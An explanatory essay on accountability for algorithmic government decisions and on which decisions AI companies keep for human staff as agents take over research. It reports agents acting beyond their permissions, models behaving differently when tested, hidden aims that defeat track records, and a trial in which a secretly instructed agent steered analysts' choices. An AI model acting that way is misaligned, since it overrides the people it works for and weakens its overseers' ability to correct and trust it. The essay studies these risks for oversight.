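The philosopher John Danaher extended Estlund's argument from experts to machines in *The Threat of Algocracy* (2016). He uses "algocracy" to mean rule by algorithm. He worries that people do not know what data governments collect about them and, above all, that they may be unable to understand how a system turns that data into a decision. He holds that public decisions are legitimate partly because the people they affect can understand and take part in them. Systems that outperform people may do so by methods that nobody can follow, so his objection still applies as they improve. Danaher recognises that refusing to use them would mean losing real benefits. He considers remedies such as human reviewers and technology that enhances people's own understanding, but doubts that they will be enough.

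The owner of a paving company could run into this problem if Diella rejected her bid as probable collusion after combining hundreds of weak clues from those 40 registers. Her lawyer might ask why and receive a list of 600 numerical weights. The software might be right, but she couldn't answer the accusation, and the voters who pay for the road couldn't tell whether the software had caught a cheat or excluded an honest firm.

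People need somebody independent of the government to understand a decision well enough to challenge it, even if they can't follow it themselves. Few citizens can follow how a central bank sets interest rates, but an opposition party can hire an economist who does, and she can publicly explain why the bank is wrong. This is a weaker standard than Danaher's, which may seem too demanding, but a system that no human expert could follow would still fail it. The public would then have to trust either the government or another machine.

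DW reported in October 2025 that the Albanian government had given no details of Diella's training data, code or human supervision. Albania's present problem is simpler, because the government could publish those details without any advance in computer science. Artan Fuga, a professor of communications, complained to DW that Diella had diverted the opposition from Rama's programme into a debate about an avatar.

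### Lessons from expert agencies

Governments have long given power to agencies that know more than the politicians who supervise them. Caputo (2025), in *(When) Should We Delegate AI Governance to AIs?*, looks to American administrative law for ways to do the same with AI. Legislators and judges often can't tell whether an agency's technical decision is right, and an agency may drift from its original purpose. Caputo writes about using AI to govern AI, but delegating procurement to AI raises the same two problems.

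When Congress delegates power to an agency, American law requires it to give the agency an "intelligible principle" to follow. The phrase comes from *J.W. Hampton v. United States*, a 1928 Supreme Court case about import duties. Congress had let the president raise or lower duties by up to half to equalise production costs at home and abroad, and he had raised the duty on barium dioxide from four cents a pound to six. The Court upheld this. A legislature can therefore delegate even a tax rate if it sets the purpose and the limits. For example, it could let software adjust a fuel duty within a narrow band to keep revenue steady. But if it told the software to tax people fairly, the software would be deciding what fairness requires.

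Caputo adds that Congress must be explicit when it delegates questions of major importance, and that some decisions may be unsuitable for delegation at all. The provision that made Rama responsible for Diella's "functioning" falls well short of these standards. A proper law would specify which tenders the software may rank, what criteria it must use, and who may overrule it.

Agencies must also give the real reasons for their decisions, not a justification invented afterwards. A court can check that an agency considered the evidence and explained itself, even when the judges could not have made the decision themselves. A language model's written explanation isn't guaranteed to give its real reasons, but an auditor could run the bridge tender again with the firms' names swapped and see whether the winner changes, which isn't possible with a committee. Caputo suggests that advances in inspecting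 AI could eventually make its decisions easier to verify than those of human agencies.

American agencies usually have to publish a proposed rule and respond to comments before adopting it. If Albania published draft specifications for comment, builders could point out when only one firm in the country makes the required type of beam. That would expose a common form of rigging, whether an official or a program wrote the draft.

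The comparison with agencies is limited because agencies consist of people whom a parliament can question and a court can punish. Engin and colleagues leave open whether AI systems could acquire the judgment needed to govern, but they argue that a human must remain answerable for a "non-delegable core" of decisions, however good the machine's output. This objection in principle need not require a person to evaluate every bid. A procurement chief could answer for the software's results if she had the power to test, correct and switch off the software.

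In Albania, Prime Minister Rama is answerable for Diella, and he is a poor choice because his own government's ministries award many of the public contracts it evaluates. An evaluator of those contracts needs independence from the government, much as a central bank governor does. Many countries give the governor a fixed term so that the government can't dismiss her over an unwelcome interest rate. Diella may be impossible to bribe, but that is little protection if Rama can order its engineers to change it.

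## Decisions that AI companies reserve for their staff

AI companies now use AI agents for much of the work of building their next models. People still decide when to start an expensive training run, when to change a safety rule and when to release a model. As agents do more of the work leading up to these decisions, companies have to say which ones will stay with people, and so far they have been vague. The best reason for reserving some of them is that nobody can yet verify an AI agent's goals, though that may become possible.

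### How much the agents already do

*Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (Pistillo, Mengesha et al., 2026) collects figures that companies have published on their use of AI. In August 2026, Anthropic had about 30,000 agents doing research and engineering at any one time. Its model Claude writes more than 90% of the code the company adds to its codebase. Between February and August, the share of AI research that Claude "leads" rose from under 1% to 26%. "Leads" means that agents complete most of a task from a general instruction, while people supervise, correct and approve the results. OpenAI's research organisation uses 5.7 days of agents' work for every day of human work.

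Pistillo and colleagues at the AI safety organisation Apollo Research use "handoff" to mean the gradual transfer of AI research to agents. They divide it into doing the work, reviewing it and making decisions. The handoff has progressed furthest in doing the work and least in making decisions. Chief executives, safety committees and other senior staff still give final approval for major steps. But in one Anthropic project, agents designed every experiment, and people contributed little except the overall direction.

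Review of AI agents' work is already mostly automatic. Anthropic's monitoring software flags about 100,000 transcripts each week, or one or two in every thousand, which implies a total of 50 to 100 million. People read about 50 of the flagged transcripts, or at most one in a million of the total. A company working at this scale can't have people approve everything its agents do, so it can only choose a small number of decisions and make sure that people really make them.

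### What the companies have committed to

OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published in November 2026, sets out different safeguards for research, use by its own staff, and release. During research, OpenAI keeps models in isolated computing environments. During staff use, it tests whether they pursue the goals it intended and monitors their behaviour closely. After release, it also guards against misuse. Treating staff use as a separate stage makes sense because an agent inside the company can do damage before any customer has access to it. In July, OpenAI described a model, built to work alone for very long periods, that had behaved during limited staff use in unwanted ways that earlier tests had not revealed. The company paused access, wrote new tests, strengthened the safeguards and then restored access.

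Some of these decisions concern whether training should go ahead. Constellation Research's *OpenAI* quotes the company's account of a two-week pause in reinforcement learning, a form of training in which a model earns rewards for good results. OpenAI was also delaying its largest planned reinforcement learning run until it had more evidence about how its models behaved. In September, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* proposed requiring structured safety documentation before any frontier reinforcement learning run continues. OpenAI aspires to make this documentation a full *safety case*, the kind of evidence-based argument used in other safety-critical industries.

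OpenAI's nonprofit parent also has a safety and security committee that can halt a release. Its chair, Zico Kolter, testified in court that the committee had twice formally requested a delay, according to the campaign group Not For Private Gain (2026). His testimony is better evidence of human control than a policy document because it shows the committee has used its power.

People at AI companies also have to decide when to change the rules. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* sets out how the company assesses severe risks from its released models and, in some cases, from internal models that might get around oversight. Leaders such as the head of safety systems and the general counsel can propose updates to the framework, according to Blockport's *OpenAI releases Frontier Governance Framework for enterprises*. That keeps named people involved, but who can approve a change that weakens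 oversight matters more.

Anthropic has committed to less. It wrote in a stock market filing in November 2026 that it was considering requiring "human review and approval of certain decisions" as agents take on more research, but Pistillo and colleagues point out that it has not said which decisions. Anthropic's limits on military use are much more specific, but they restrict its customers rather than its own research.

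Microsoft has drafted rules for its models instead of its staff. THE Journal reported in *Microsoft Drafts AI Code of Conduct, Emphasizes Human Control* (2026) that the company's draft Humanist AI Code of Conduct ranks human control above capability, autonomy and finishing a task. Under the draft, a model must accept shutdown and must fail a task rather than work around the rules. For example, if an agent running tests overnight needs a password it doesn't have, it should stop and report that it failed, even if it could find the password in a colleague's files. Microsoft was not yet using the draft in training, and plans to use a revised version to guide development from 2027.

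AI agents at several companies have already acted beyond their permissions, so putting a limit in writing does not ensure that they obey it. Companies struggle to make models follow even ordinary rules about how to talk to users. *SpecEval* (Ahmed, Klyman et al., 2025) tested models against their developers' published rules, with each developer's own model as the judge. Anthropic's models complied about 82% of the time, OpenAI's 76% and Google's 64%. Those models are now old, and some of the failures came from badly worded rules. One of OpenAI's rules called for only generic advice in an emergency, so the judges marked models down for explaining how to perform CPR. Better wording would help, but companies would still have to test whether their models obey.

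### Measuring which decisions stay with people

Pistillo and colleagues want the US government's Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence to write a standard for what companies disclose about handoff. They suggest three disclosures for decisions that need authorisation.

A company would first list the decisions that no agent may make. Examples include approving a costly training run, scaling up experiments, deploying a model inside or outside the company, weakening the oversight of agents, and retiring a model. The list would also include the seemingly technical choice of which saved version of a model to develop further, because that choice could carry a hidden flaw into every later version.

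The company would then explain how it ensures that the people approving these decisions use their own judgment. It could plant flawed proposals among the real ones and count how many the reviewers reject, as airports do to test their screeners. For example, an agent might propose switching off a monitor that slows down training, and cite a test result that isn't in the logs. A manager who approved the proposal would fail the test. As Pistillo and colleagues acknowledge, such tests probably overstate how careful reviewers usually are, because people are more careful when they suspect a test.

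Finally, the company would report every case in which an agent made a reserved decision anyway.

This standard would only require companies to disclose which decisions they reserve for staff, so a company could comply while reserving almost none. The disclosures would still be of some use, because regulators could compare the lists and ask why one company lets AI agents relax their own monitoring when its rivals don't. But a government that wants people to keep certain decisions would eventually have to name those decisions itself.

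Reserving decisions for staff also loses much of its value if agents determine which options the staff consider. Suppose agents spend six months selecting experiments, and all the promising results favour a design that is hard to monitor. The executive who approves the next training run could still choose another design, but none would be well researched. Pistillo and colleagues would therefore also measure how independently agents work on each kind of task and how much computing power they can use without permission. They want these figures for each line of research, because a company-wide average can hide one line in which agents do all the work.

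### Fifty analysts and a coin toss

Anthropic's *How AI agents shape experts' judgment calls* (2026) describes the usual assumption that when experts work with agents, the agent writes the code and offers advice, but the expert makes the important decisions. *Who's Aligned to Whom?*, by Herdağdelen, Joren and Tamkin, tested this assumption in a randomised trial with 50 professional analysts. Pistillo and colleagues cite the trial as evidence that a person's formal approval may not amount to a human decision.

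Each analyst worked for about an hour with Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, on data about a fictional farming cooperative. They had to estimate how much an advisory service improved farms' productivity, and then recommend whether to expand or end it. The cooperative's board wanted a gain of about 3% to 4% but had not defined productivity. The analysts therefore faced four choices, which the Chinese news site 凤凰网's *现实版“思想钢印”！Anthropic惊悚实验曝光，86%顶尖专家关键决策被AI控制* (2026) sets out:

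- whether to measure the harvest per hectare or per unit of operating cost
- whether to look at how farms changed after they enrolled in the service, or to compare enrolled farms with the cooperative's other farms and adjust for their differences
- whether to estimate the effect on the enrolled farms only or on the whole cooperative
- whether to count every farm equally or give large farms more weight

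Each time, both options were defensible, and the choice could move the estimate by several percentage points, enough to change whether the service met the board's target.

For every choice, a coin toss determined which option the agent was secretly instructed to argue for. The agent had to argue honestly, without falsifying data, and to change its position if the data clearly pointed the other way. The analysts did not know about the coin toss, and none guessed.

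*Fachleute folgen dem Agenten, ohne es zu merken* (Cornelißen, 2026) reports that analysts chose the AI agent's option 86% of the time, when 50% would have meant it had no influence. Even analysts who had already taken a side switched in 60% of cases when the agent disagreed. When asked afterwards to justify their choices, 77% repeated the agent's arguments, sometimes almost word for word, but only 15% mentioned the agent. More than half considered the final recommendation more their own than the agent's.

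The 86% covers the four analytical choices, not the final recommendation. A coin toss also set the agent's position on the recommendation, but the effect was smaller, at 17 percentage points, and could be due to chance. This is only mildly reassuring, because the agent's positions on the four earlier choices alone predicted 82% of the recommendations to expand or end the service, in an analysis that Herdağdelen and colleagues had not planned in advance. Always guessing the more common recommendation would have been right 61% of the time.

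An executive deciding whether to release a model could be in much the same position. She reads a report that puts the rate of dangerous behaviour at 0.4%, below the company's limit of 0.5%. An AI agent chose which tests to include and whether to count the transcripts in which the model seemed to be joking. Different but equally reasonable choices might have produced a figure of 0.7%. She still decides whether 0.4% is acceptable, but the agent has already made the choices that put the figure below the limit.

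The trial was clearly limited. It used a single task with invented data, and the analysts knew the statistical methods but not farming. Nearly a third of them had two years' experience or less. Herdağdelen and colleagues registered their analysis plan only after the first 17 participants had begun. A release committee would also have more time, and colleagues to argue with. On the other hand, agents favour some options even when nobody tells them to. Without special instructions, the agent chose the same five options in 91% of runs. If ten analysts at one company asked it for help, they would probably reach the same answer, and their manager might mistake this for ten independent opinions.

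The results also show a weakness in the test with planted flaws. That test detects managers who accept bad advice, but neither option in this trial was wrong. A manager could reject every flawed proposal and still let the agent settle every close call. To detect that, a company could copy the trial by having agents argue for randomly chosen sides on some low-stakes questions and measuring how often its managers follow them.

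### Hard-to-reverse decisions and unverified values

Pistillo and colleagues argue that people should keep these decisions, even if agents are becoming better at research than their supervisors, because companies cannot guarantee that their agents are aligned, meaning that the agents reliably pursue the goals their developers intend. Some models detect when they are being tested and behave differently. Standard tests recently failed to distinguish Anthropic's ordinary models from one that researchers had trained to be misaligned.

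A company can tolerate not knowing an agent's aims when the agent's mistakes are easy to undo. If the agent chooses a pointless experiment, the company loses some computing time and runs another. But if it publishes a model's weights, the numbers that make the model work, anyone can copy them and the company can never get them back. So as long as nobody can verify an agent's values, people should keep the decisions that are hard to reverse.

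Reversibility is a better guide than importance to which decisions staff should make, but it takes some thought to judge. A company that turns off a monitor for a weekend may not be able to undo the effects by turning it on again on Monday, because it can't be sure what its agents did in the meantime. If an agent altered the training data for the next model, that model may inherit the agent's aims and pass them on when it helps build its own successor. Companies should therefore let only staff decide to weaken oversight, even temporarily.

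It seems right to let software stop an agent or a training run and to leave the decision to restart it to a person. Pistillo and colleagues include shutdowns among the decisions that a company might reserve for people, but a company can usually restart what it has stopped, and waiting for a person can be dangerous. In one incident at OpenAI, monitoring software flagged an agent's behaviour within 15 minutes and a person began to review it three minutes later, but the run continued for another two and a half hours. OpenAI now stops a training job automatically if its monitoring detects that the model has reached the internet, according to *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026), from the Japanese news site 日本時事新聞. A misaligned agent could abuse the power to stop work by interrupting safety research, but people would have a chance to notice and restart the research.

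This objection is unusual because it would still apply to an AI agent whose past decisions were as good as the best person's, but not to one known to decide as well in every future case. Suppose an agent has recommended for or against releasing 1,000 models, and the best safety officer in the industry agreed with it every time. That is good evidence about ordinary cases. But an agent with a hidden aim would also give good advice until bad advice would serve that aim, so the agent's record can't rule out a hidden aim.

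This objection is therefore about accuracy, but better performance alone will not answer it. A more capable agent may also be better at concealing its aims, which would strengthen the case for human control until verification methods caught up. Susienka's objection to machine judges is different, because proving that a machine has good values would not make it able to bear the moral weight of sentencing someone.

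Nobody can verify an executive's values either. A chief executive may own shares that will rise if the company releases a model before its rival does. But people have long experience of greedy executives, and can sue them, dismiss them or send them to prison. Agents that run on the same model may also all share a flaw, including the agents that check the others, whereas an executive's greed doesn't automatically spread to colleagues. These differences support human control, but not control by one person with a financial interest. Requiring approval from several people, some of whom gain nothing from the release, would be safer.

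Some AI companies have begun to allow outside checks. In November 2026, OpenAI announced in *Our first phase of embedded assessments* that four organisations would independently evaluate its models' alignment, safeguards and monitoring. Apollo Research is one of them, so Pistillo and colleagues have an interest in more verification, though that doesn't make their argument wrong. They warn that voluntary checks have been weak. In the most extensive assessment so far, by the research organisation METR at Anthropic, redactions hid most of the decisive evidence. A planned check on how much computing power Anthropic devotes to safety was also dropped partway through.

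If verification improves, companies could hand decisions over to AI systems gradually, starting with those whose mistakes are easiest to undo. A company that reserves a decision because verification is still too weak should say in advance what evidence would persuade it to stop. Otherwise it may drop the rule when it becomes inconvenient, or keep it long after the reason no longer applies.

### What human approval costs

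Anthropic reports that Claude spends about 80% of the time in its working sessions waiting for human input. In a ten-hour session with two hours of work and eight of waiting, making the agent twice as fast would save one hour, while removing the wait would save eight. As agents get faster, people take up a larger share of the time, and a company gains more by leaving them out. Pistillo and colleagues expect competition to increase the pressure to do so, because companies believe that an early lead could become permanent. Delay could also harm the public if it keeps a model from finding security flaws in hospital software before criminals do.

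However, most of that waiting is presumably for ordinary instructions and answers, not for decisions about training runs or releases. A two-day review before a three-month training run lengthens the project by about 2%. Delay is therefore a strong argument against having people approve every step, but a weak one against reserving a dozen major decisions a year for staff.

The more serious worry is that approval becomes a formality. If an incident produced 5,000 warnings and Anthropic's staff kept reading 50 a week, they would need almost two years to read them all. They could read faster in an emergency, but probably less carefully.

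Even an executive with plenty of time may have good reason to approve what the agent proposes. The economists Philippe Aghion and Jean Tirole, whom Pistillo and colleagues cite, distinguished formal authority, the right to decide, from real authority, which tends to belong to whoever has the information. A manager who knows less than her subordinate often does best to accept his proposal, provided they want roughly the same thing. She can usually judge whether a human subordinate shares her aims, but nobody can verify this for an AI agent, so deferring to a better-informed agent is much riskier.

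An employee who reviews an AI system's decisions needs some information that did not come from that system. Herdağdelen and colleagues suggest that agents present the best argument for each option. For a major release, a company could have one agent argue in favour and another against. This might only shift influence to whichever agent argued better, so the company would need to test the method.

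The company should also publish how often its committee rejects proposals from AI agents. If the committee has approved 200 proposals and rejected none, the proposals may all have been good, or nobody may have read them properly. Planting flaws in a few proposals and checking whether the committee catches them would help the company find out which.
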